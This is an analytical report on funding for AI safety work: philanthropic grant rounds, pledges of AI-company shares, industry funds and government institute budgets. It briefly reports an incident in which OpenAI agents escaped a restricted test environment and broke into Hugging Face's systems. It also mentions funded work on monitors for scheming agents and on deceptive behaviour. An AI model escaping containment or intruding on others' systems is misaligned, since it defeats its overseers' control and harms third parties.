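The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants, against a forecast of $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn supplied $34.1 million and Moskovitz, new to the round, $29.0 million. SFF had told applicants to expect $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track, which is about avoiding concentrations of authority, but the track's three evaluators directed $31.2 million, almost half the total and about $10 million each. Main Track evaluators directed $13.5 million,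 within its forecast of $10 million to $20 million.

A second donor can't fully explain this, because something similar happened in 2025, when Tallinn was the only donor. That year the Freedom evaluators directed $14.0 million, compared with the same forecast, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million. Evaluators in every track could fund any eligible applicant, so the track totals mostly show who chose the grants. The funders probably valued those evaluators' judgement more than the organisers had assumed.

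It was also unclear who had the final say. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused uncertainty, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". After publishing the results, SFF withdrew its recommendation for one researcher over public statements it found objectionable.

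Part of the trouble came from a new panel of outside organisations, which reviewed 30 to 35 of the proposed grants and gave a positive or negative opinion or abstained. SFC first told evaluators that the panel could veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this a miscommunication and says the opinions are not binding. Nine organisations take part, but only four have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

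Three of those four received recommendations in SFF's 2025 round, worth $289,000, $919,000 and $777,000. They know the field well, but they have a conflict of interest because they could compete for money with the applicants they review. Applicants can't judge whether this conflict affected any opinion, because SFC keeps each organisation's answers private and five of the reviewers are anonymous.

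### Small grants and delegated budgets

A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a researcher whose salary runs out next month. SFF therefore gives about 40 people, called Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 that each can award without anyone else's approval. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. An application also usually needs a Speculation Grant to be considered in the main round, and the support of one Speculator is normally enough.

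The later round checks these quick decisions. When it recommends money for an organisation that already has a Speculation Grant, the early payment goes back into the Speculator's budget. In 2025 the round endorsed $6.15 million that Speculators had already paid out. They had paid another $0.59 million beyond what the round recommended for the recipients, a fairly small excess given how much faster they decided.

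Regranting means giving someone else a budget and letting them choose the recipients. Manifund does this publicly through individual regrantors, who don't need a committee's agreement. The research nonprofit FAR.AI has run a similar programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, a shortage of evaluators limited the programme to researchers nominated by experts.

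Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, combines delegation with a version of the S-process that several funders can use at once. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* how they share costs. Suppose one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to the total each is giving away, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. If their budgets are equal, the first pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000. This reduces the temptation to wait for another funder to pay.

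Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant. Selected "direct grantors" can pay a project immediately and recover the money from the first sums allocated to it in the next round. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, up to $900,000 in total on the $45 million in grants expected in the first round. The fee pays for work that other funders expect people to do in their spare time, but it also gives evaluators a reason to attract more donors and recommend more spending.

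BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes some of the smallest grants. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them that year, for a total of $9.15 million and an average of about $7,200. Its "rapid grants" take about 15 minutes to apply for and five days to decide. The Resolution grant alone is 17 times as large as all of BlueDot's grants together. Coefficient, which funded the Resolution grant, also provides much of BlueDot's money, having given it $25.6 million in 2025 to spend over three years.

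Small grants have been unreliable. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 a year, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. EA Funds, its parent organisation, has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund and promises early, fast grants and some tolerance of failure.

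Delegating grant decisions makes an evaluator's personal views matter more. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, for example, describes a strategy limited to projects that might delay or avert an unaligned superintelligence, including technical work ambitious enough to apply to such a system. Someone maintaining a database of test results for today's models would have a hard time getting a grant under that strategy. Applicants whose work is useful but unexciting may struggle to find any individual grantmaker who is keen to fund it. Calls for proposals suit such work better, provided the funder asks for it.

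Schmidt Sciences runs open calls for proposals that suit academic careers. Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026) lists a 2026 call offering $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Decisions were due in the summer, but Schmidt had announced no winners by 1 November.

Some governance work depends on people a nonprofit can't hire with a grant. For example, inspections between rival AI developers need the developers' consent. SFF is trying a prize of $5 million to $20 million for whoever gets independently supervised inspections between leading developers started. The prize costs SFF nothing if no inspection happens, but the organisers have to find money for the work in the meantime. SFF will consider separate grants to help them.

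### One donor's share of the field

When one organisation supplies most of the money, its internal problems affect the whole field. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, admitted that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding for such work. Researchers with good proposals went unfunded because the organisation was slow to hire. Favaloro added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Staffing was therefore only part of the problem, although researchers may not prepare proposals if they doubt that anyone will read them.

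*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal from Coefficient, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, but that most of it depends on a tiny number of advisers. Many of the same people have roles at more than one funder. Lightcone Commons' evaluators include the heads of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and the Transformative AI Fund, and the founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences. Any assumptions these people share are especially hard to correct because, unlike a malaria charity that can count infections, AI safety funders cannot count the catastrophes that a policy paper prevented.

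Humanity AI, a coalition of ten founding partners including the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations, plans to spend $500 million over five years in the US (Humanity AI, 2026). In September it opened a $10 million call for community-led projects, prioritising education, labour, and the arts and humanities. It is looking for teachers, workers and artists who have not usually seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI, and gives priority to projects that use open models, which researchers can run without a developer's permission.

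Manifund's digest doesn't include Humanity AI. Adding it at $100 million a year would lower Coefficient's 2026 share only from 54% to 51%, so the concentration is not just a result of how Manifund defines the field. But grantmakers disagree about priorities. One worried about human extinction could rank two proposals in the opposite order from one worried about schools, and has far more to spend.

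Concentrated funding can also affect who advises governments. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics worried that the fellows would steer lawmakers' attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms. But Congress lacks technical staff, and the fellows still work for the offices that take them on. The arrangement gives one donor unusual influence over which experts advise Congress and federal agencies, though it isn't evidence that the fellows changed any particular law.

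Grantees can reduce their dependence on any one funder by finding several. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) argues that diverse funding helps FAR.AI maintain its independence, and lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund supported by AI developers. Having several funders is better protection than a single grant, but these funders are not fully separate. Open Philanthropy provided the $55 million that founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, and Moskovitz now supplies nearly half the money in SFF's main round.

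The best argument for a dominant donor is that it can overcome the public-good problem described earlier. A donor who can pay for a whole project and cares about the total benefit has no reason to wait for others to give. Coefficient could give Resolution a base of $108 million without recruiting other donors, and it can employ specialists whose salaries a foundation giving away $1 million a year couldn't justify. It can also be patient. It supported the research group Epoch AI for four years before more than doubling that support with a $68 million renewal.

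These advantages are substantial, and without Coefficient the field would probably be much smaller rather than more diverse. Several of the problems come from too few people making decisions, which a donor can fix without giving less. For example, Moskovitz contributed to the SFF round, where evaluators can use money from the same fortune to fund projects that Coefficient's staff would turn down.

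Delegation doesn't protect grantees if the donor's money disappears. The FTX Future Fund had committed more than $100 million to various causes, including AI safety, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. Its staff resigned within days, and some grantees never received money they had planned around. Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth is much more secure, but if Coefficient changed its mind about funding this work, all the other funders in Manifund's digest together could barely replace the money.

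## Donations from AI companies, their founders and their staff

Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came from Facebook, but the next large fortunes available for AI safety are in shares of AI developers. Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised to give charitable causes of all kinds stock worth about $250 billion at the November offer price. That is more than a hundred times what Manifund's listed funders expect to give in 2026. Most of the stock can't be sold yet, the largest part of the commitment isn't legally binding, and the donors haven't said how much will go to safety.

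### How shares become grants

An Anthropic employee who wants to fund safety research with company shares goes through roughly four steps:

1. Pledge the shares. Under the company's matching plan, as described by Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Anthropic adds three shares for every one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for one for newer staff. A pledge of 10,000 shares can therefore bring 40,000 to charity, worth $3.3 million at the offer price of $83.
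2. Wait for the lock-up to end. A lock-up is a period after a listing when insiders can't sell. For most Anthropic shareholders it lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner after the company reports its first-quarter results.
3. Transfer the shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that takes legal ownership while the donor recommends grants. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately, and the charity can sell the shares without paying capital gains tax.
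4. Recommend grants. US law sets no minimum annual payout for these accounts, so the money can stay there for years.

Wealthier donors can set up a private foundation instead, which must spend about 5% of its assets each year. They can also use an ordinary company, which has no minimum payout but gets no charitable tax treatment.

### What is binding in Anthropic's pledges

| Donor | Shares promised | Value at $83 | What binds the donor | When the shares can be sold |
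|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 80% of about 1.69 billion | $112bn | Nothing; they can revoke the pledges | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $70bn | Anthropic has contributed the shares, but it owns the fund | No timetable for giving |
| Staff | About 240 million (estimate) | $20bn | A gift is final once a charity owns the shares | Mostly spring 2027 |
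| Company match for staff | About 560 million (estimate) | $46bn | Written plan | Mostly spring 2027 |

The staff and matching figures come from TechCrunch's estimates, which Canelakes reports at $95 a share. The four rows total about 18% of Anthropic's shares as of June, close to the company's figure of roughly 20% reported in ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026).

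The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic describes it in its share filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. Its value changes quickly. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the latest private share price in October. A month later, the same shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price. The founders could give this much away without losing control of the company, because each needs to keep only 2% of their ordinary shares to retain a say in how their special voting share is used.

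The Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment, but no outside charity has a right to its money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a wholly owned company that could give to nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the first such rise would come at $124.50 a share.

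Independent safety groups may get little from this fund. Anthropic says it will keep its AI safety and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) inside the company because that work also has commercial value. The fund is for other kinds of giving, and it can't use its shares for lobbying or political donations, which rules out some of the advocacy that AI safety donors support.

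Canelakes lists cash commitments from Anthropic of $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a programme that places early-career workers in nonprofits, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, and $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the $40 million is mainly for AI safety, and it pays for advocacy rather than research. Anthropic has separately backed small pooled funds for research.

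The staff programme looks more promising. About half of Anthropic's employees take part, many of them know the field well, and they can choose recipients without the board's agreement. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match because it dilutes their holdings. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that prospective investors had already seen a non-cash charge for the match in the company's accounts.

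### The $40 billion projection

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the figure to a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that a year would amount to $37 billion.

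Both inputs are uncertain. The $370 billion depends on share prices and on donors keeping promises they can revoke. The 10% payout rate is twice the legal minimum for a private foundation, and at 5% the total would be $18.5 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

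The projection also covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. But AI safety is a small field, so even a modest share would change it substantially. If 5% of the $37 billion went to safety, that would roughly equal the total Manifund's listed funders expect to give in 2026.

Expected donations already affect current spending. Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion partly because it expected others to give more to such work. According to Pollard, Berger said Coefficient might grow a lot because it wants "to spend faster in response to these trends". This makes sense if the new donors arrive, but otherwise charities that expanded early will have to find the money elsewhere.

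### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid out

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so it doesn't depend on founders keeping a promise. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values its 26% stake at about $130 billion. That implies OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the same as at the October 2025 restructuring, so the estimate is probably out of date. At the restructuring, the foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for work to reduce AI's risks.

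Most of the amounts below come from Manifund, which relies on the foundation's statements and on a September 2026 report in Inside Philanthropy.

| Stage | All programmes | AI resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term promise | $25bn | Included in the $25bn, with no separate figure |
| Planned over about a year | At least $1bn | No separate figure |
| Announced | $815m in seven commitments | More than $130m "being finalised" in June |
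| Approved grant agreements | More than $750m | No separate figure |
| Disbursed | Nearly $200m | No separate figure |
| List of grants published by 1 November | For some programmes | None |

The foundation has therefore paid out less than 1% of its long-term promise. Its $1 billion target for the year counts approved agreements, so it could meet the target with most of the cash still in its account. That isn't unusual for multi-year grants, but a headline commitment is a poor guide to what researchers can spend now.

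AI resilience is broader than AI safety research. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million for AI safety in 2026. That looks optimistic, given that the foundation had published no list of these grants by November.

The foundation has been much more open about a different programme. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 US nonprofits sharing $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. They include legal aid offices, arts centres and local newsrooms. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI products or none. These terms are generous, and there is no obvious reason the foundation couldn't offer them to safety researchers too.

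Staffing may explain some of the delay. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the AI resilience team, and Manifund could identify only three members by name. The team has no application process, so researchers have to wait for it to find them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

Developers had tried a pooled fund before any of these pledges. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. The forum's AI Safety Fund followed late that year with more than $10 million. Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations also contributed. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund, so there was an outside organisation between the developers and the researchers they were paying.

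The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the AI Safety Fund's second group of grants, which gave 11 organisations more than $5 million. The fund chose from over 100 proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content. For example, Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and FAR.AI received money to study gaps in the safety of language models.

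Meridian, the fund's outside manager, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over the fund. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks. It hasn't said that the fund will close, but Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

The fund was tiny compared with its sponsors' revenues. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes. The fund's history suggests that developers can agree to pay for shared research, but that a voluntary fund with no schedule of further payments can run out.

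### If AI shares fall by 80%

A grantmaker that relies on AI shares will have less to give when those shares fall. Suppose it has $10 billion and gives away 10% of its assets each year, so its budget is $1 billion. AI shares then fall by 80%.

| Share of assets in AI companies | Budget after the fall, other assets unchanged | Budget after the fall, other assets down 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200m | $200m |
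| 50% | $600m | $475m |
| 10% | $920m | $695m |

A grantmaker with all its assets in AI shares could keep its budget at $1 billion, but it would run out of money in two years. If it had already committed $400 million a year to current grantees, a $200 million budget would not cover those grants and would leave nothing for new applicants.

A fall of this size is possible. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, as did Meta, Facebook's parent, between 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy cut its planned 2022 giving to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million after technology shares fell. Meta also builds AI models, so even the fortune that now pays for much of the field is partly exposed to an AI crash.

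The cause of the crash would determine whether the need for safety money fell too. If AI progress had stalled, there would be fewer new models to test. Researchers and computing power would probably also become cheaper, so $200 million would buy more than a fifth of the earlier work. But shares could also collapse because developers had borrowed too much for data centres, or because competition had driven down prices. The models would then be just as capable as before, and developers short of money might cut safety staff. TNW argues that the budget for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for it grew stronger. This seems right if debt or competition caused the crash, but mostly wrong if stalled progress did.

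A funder might also have reason to keep some AI shares. Roth Tran (2019), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, showed that a charity can do better by investing in companies whose activities it opposes, because it then has more money when those activities grow. By this reasoning, AI shares would gain most if AI became very powerful, which is when safety work might matter most. But the charity would then profit from companies it may need to criticise. Whether or not a funder accepts this argument, it could protect itself from the worst of the market risk by holding enough cash to cover its existing grants.

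Many of Anthropic's donors can't yet make this choice because of the lock-ups.

### Funders who invested in developers

Several of the field's main funders have ties to Anthropic that go back to its start. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which the company announced in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic, according to Manifund) also invested. Four of the eight funders compared earlier (Coefficient, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences) therefore either invested in that round or have a principal donor who did. Those four gave about 85% of Manifund's total for 2025.

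Most of the money for that 85% of AI safety grants came from older fortunes rather than Anthropic shares. The announcement shows who invested in 2021 but not what they own today. According to Pollard, a spokesperson told the New York Times that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. The nonprofit's name isn't public. If it funds AI safety, Anthropic's share price still affects how much it can give.

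People also move between funders and developers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationship in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. At that time, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. The foundation has also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient and Michael Belinsky, who ran Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

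Moves like these are hard to avoid when few people know the subject well, and the foundation probably makes better grants with experienced staff. But a grantmaker who might later want a job at a developer, or at its foundation, has a reason not to fund that developer's harshest critics.

### Can a watchdog take this money?

The main criticism is that the organisations meant to watch AI companies come to depend on those companies' wealth. TNW's example is Redwood Research, which had a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient when OpenAI brought it in to investigate an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from the evaluator METR.

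The example is weaker than it looks because Coefficient's money comes mainly from Facebook, and its donors' known stake was in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. If the funding biased Redwood at all, it could just as easily have made Redwood too hard on OpenAI. The worry will be more serious if Anthropic's staff become major donors to the groups that examine Anthropic.

Berger replies that somebody has to pay for this work before governments are ready to, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Semafor, in an interview that TNW quotes. Coefficient gives away shares in the AI companies it invests in, which supports that claim for new investments.

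Unconditional gifts are one possible way to protect a recipient's independence, because a donor with no say over methods or publication can't veto a finding. But the recipient may still be reluctant to displease the donor if it wants another grant when the money runs out, so a longer grant on the same terms protects it better.

A nonprofit can also reduce its dependence on any one donor by having many. Roughly 2,600 Anthropic employees take part in the giving programme, and no single one could close a large nonprofit by withdrawing support. But they all work for the same company and hold its shares, so a report that damaged Anthropic would be more likely to upset many of them at once than to upset a similar number of unconnected donors. Donor-advised funds also allow anonymous gifts, so outsiders may not be able to tell how much of a watchdog's income comes from Anthropic staff.

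Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees, and METR refuses payment from developers. Astralis had still raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, so its policy doesn't make fundraising impossible. The policy might be harder for the whole field to adopt, because Astralis's expected $100 million for 2026 is only about 5% of Manifund's total, and the largest new fortunes belong to people whose gifts Astralis would refuse. As Manifund describes it, the policy also doesn't mention outside investors, who can have as much at stake in a developer's share price as its employees do.

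The evidence that donors have changed a watchdog's conclusions is much weaker than the evidence that they have ties to watchdogs. TNW documents Redwood's funding but doesn't identify any finding that was altered or suppressed. Donors may have influenced the choice of topics in the AI Safety Fund's second group of grants, since none of the 11 project titles refers to auditing a particular developer. But the fund had asked for technical research, which the developers would have had reasons to want even if they didn't mind being audited.

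Favourable ratings are just as hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published an AI Safety Index in summer 2025 that gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. That could reflect bias, or Anthropic could have had better safety practices than its competitors. A more useful comparison would be to give evaluators with different funders the same access to the same model and check whether those funded by its developer were more lenient.

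## Government budgets for AI safety

A government institute can test a developer's models without relying on the company's profits or donations from its employees. But it does rely on ministers and legislators, who can change its budget, staff pay and purpose, and who often want the developers whose models it tests to invest in their country.

### From a spending decision to a test

In the UK, the Treasury agrees a multi-year settlement with each department, and Parliament votes on the department's totals every year. Ministers then divide the money among programmes. The memorandum that DSIT (2026) published with its 2026/27 budget gives separate totals for bodies such as the Met Office but none for UK AISI, a directorate inside the department. Parliament therefore votes on more than £16 billion without voting on the institute's share. According to the memorandum, allocations may also change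 during the year as ministers redeploy unspent money.

UK AISI's mandate guides how it spends its share. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the institute exists to understand what advanced systems can do, help developers strengthen them before release, and give the government independent evidence. Most of that work needs specialist staff, but some of the money goes to people outside the institute. According to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, the institute's £5 million Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project. The fund could therefore support at least 25 projects.

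In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. Congress funds the department through an annual act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The president proposes a budget, the House and Senate write their own versions, and the two chambers reconcile their versions.

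The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, relies more on contractors. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Institute | Latest budget | Latest headcount | How long the money lasts | Legal power to demand access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60m planned for 2026/27, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff (July 2026) | Plans run to 2029/30 | No |
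| CAISI | $11.0m for fiscal 2026; $28.0m requested for fiscal 2027 | None in NIST's June 2026 budget update | One year at a time | No |
| EU AI Office | Comes out of the Commission's wider budget | More than 125 (2025) | Seven-year EU budget, with annual votes | Yes |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years from 2024 | None given with the budget | Five years | No |

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The total combines $10 million from Congress with half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, because the loan covers two years. The government granted the loan for a narrower set of tasks, before CAISI had its present name or mission.

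### Annual and multi-year money

Congress finished the 2026 budget only at the end of January, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. An agency still waiting for its budget in October can't safely promise a job or a two-year contract.

Government budgets also have to be planned long before the money is spent. In June 2026, NIST was already looking ahead to its budget for fiscal 2028, which starts 15 months later, in October 2027. Narayan reported that, in UK AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would be eight times as long by the time the money arrived. IFP points out that the 2027 request was already out of date, because the administration prepared it before Anthropic's Claude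 Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks unaided.

Gates and Szakal show that the administration's requested increase for CAISI comes with cuts at its parent agency, NIST. The request would reduce funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million while adding $17.0 million for AI. The House's version gives the laboratories slightly less, $725.4 million. CAISI has political support, and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). But other NIST laboratories would lose staff and projects as CAISI grew.

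IFP estimates that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million a year and that one that could do everything the president's AI Action Plan assigns it would cost $84 million. The 2027 budget request would therefore pay for roughly the minimal version, which could test new models for the gravest risks but would do little work with industry or foreign partners.

Even the $84 million estimate looks tight on computing, which would get about $5.7 million a year by IFP's percentages. Running nine models eight times each through the agent leaderboard described earlier would cost about $320,000, so the centre could afford about 18 exercises of that size a year. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private donor, has given grants to IFP, which produced the most detailed estimate of what the US government should spend.

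NIST's leaders could find some of the money themselves. According to IFP, they have discretion over roughly 70% of the agency's main research account, which totals about $1.1 billion. But less sympathetic leaders could use the same discretion to take the money away.

UK AISI can plan further ahead because the government has set out its budget until 2029/30. At 2% inflation, a flat budget of £60 million a year would buy in 2029/30 what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. But if the extra £120 million covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year over that period.

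### Government pay and company pay

IFP estimates that a technical employee earning $195,200, the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale, costs about $350,000 including benefits and overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $11.0 million would pay for about 31 people, with nothing left for computing, and $28.0 million would pay for about 80.

AI developers can pay researchers far more than the government can. The average Anthropic employee's shares were worth about $44 million when the company listed, or about 225 years of the top federal salary. That average includes early employees with very large holdings, and new recruits will get much less, but a researcher who chooses CAISI over a developer may still be giving up a fortune. IFP thinks NIST will have to use the special authorities that let it pay senior scientists above the ordinary cap.

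UK AISI has more room on pay. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names access to talent and developers' cooperation as the two things that have made the institute's work possible.

UK AISI also has to compete with charities for senior staff. Its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, now leads Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about twice UK AISI's planned budget for the year. So philanthropy can weaken a public institute as well as fund work the institute doesn't do, although the research Irving leads may benefit governments too.

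Low pay probably affects who applies as well as how many. Government can still attract people who want to influence policy or see classified information. Others may treat a few years in government as preparation for a job at an AI developer, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test.

### New names and new missions

The British and American institutes both started in 2023 as AI Safety Institutes, under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and President Biden respectively. Both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025, after elections brought other parties to power.

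The UK institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT's *Performance report* says the new name reflects a focus on national security risks. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse. The government said the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. Labour had been in government for seven months by then, and Donald Trump had been back in office for less than four weeks, so the American election may have influenced the change at least as much as the British one.

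In the US, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign competition. According to Gates and Szakal, NIST justifies the extra money in 2027 first by citing American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It then lists the practical tasks of testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing leading Chinese models, and tracking AI progress.

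A minister could do this because no statute fixed the centre's purpose. Even the AI Action Plan, which sets out much of CAISI's current work, only makes non-binding recommendations to agencies.

The testing itself probably changed less than the language did. Tests for help with hacking or biological weapons fit both the old and new names, while work on bias fits the new ones badly. The UK institute has also kept studying loss of control, the risk least obviously covered by "security". In a letter to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, it warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange in which Burnham, a Labour prime minister, read the letter to members of Parliament. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it a global asset.

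The security label may even help attract funding, since a defence ministry is unlikely to pay for research on fairness. Narayan told Parliament that the UK put £115 million from its Defence Investment Plan into two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

### Testing by permission

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal right to see a model. It has agreements with the major developers and a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. CAISI, its US counterpart, also needs an agreement before it can test a model that a developer keeps private. A developer can decline, offer limited access, or hand over a model too late for thorough tests.

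In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their launch and that the government had then advised companies on how to protect themselves. The institute can currently warn the public about a model but cannot stop its release. The peer who raised the matter wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent dangerous launches.

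The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly found in November that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants statutory powers, but acknowledges that companies in the US and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A British law could make access a condition of selling in the UK, but it would be much weaker against a developer willing to leave that market.

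Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and fine companies that refuse to cooperate.

Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download them and governments can test them without permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI may do so much work on Chinese models partly because they are the easiest to get, as well as being politically interesting.

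### Public research programmes

UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for research into making AI systems behave as intended. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Schmidt Sciences and other charitable funders among the backers, but found no published breakdown of their contributions. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was contributing $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund.

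UK AISI wrote the research agenda that applicants respond to, so a public body chooses the topics. It also has a board of expert advisers, whose members have included Zico Kolter, a director of OpenAI. OpenAI said its money would not influence the existing selection process. That is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't clear who makes the final choice, whether other backers can reserve their share for favoured topics, or whether any of them see proposals early. Early access would matter because proposals contain unpublished ideas that a developer could use.

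The companies get good value even without special rights. OpenAI put in about £5.6 million and can read the results of research worth nearly five times as much. It can also hire the people the grants train and cite its support for a government programme when critics say it neglects safety. AWS has contributed cloud computing, which may lead researchers to build their experiments on its systems.

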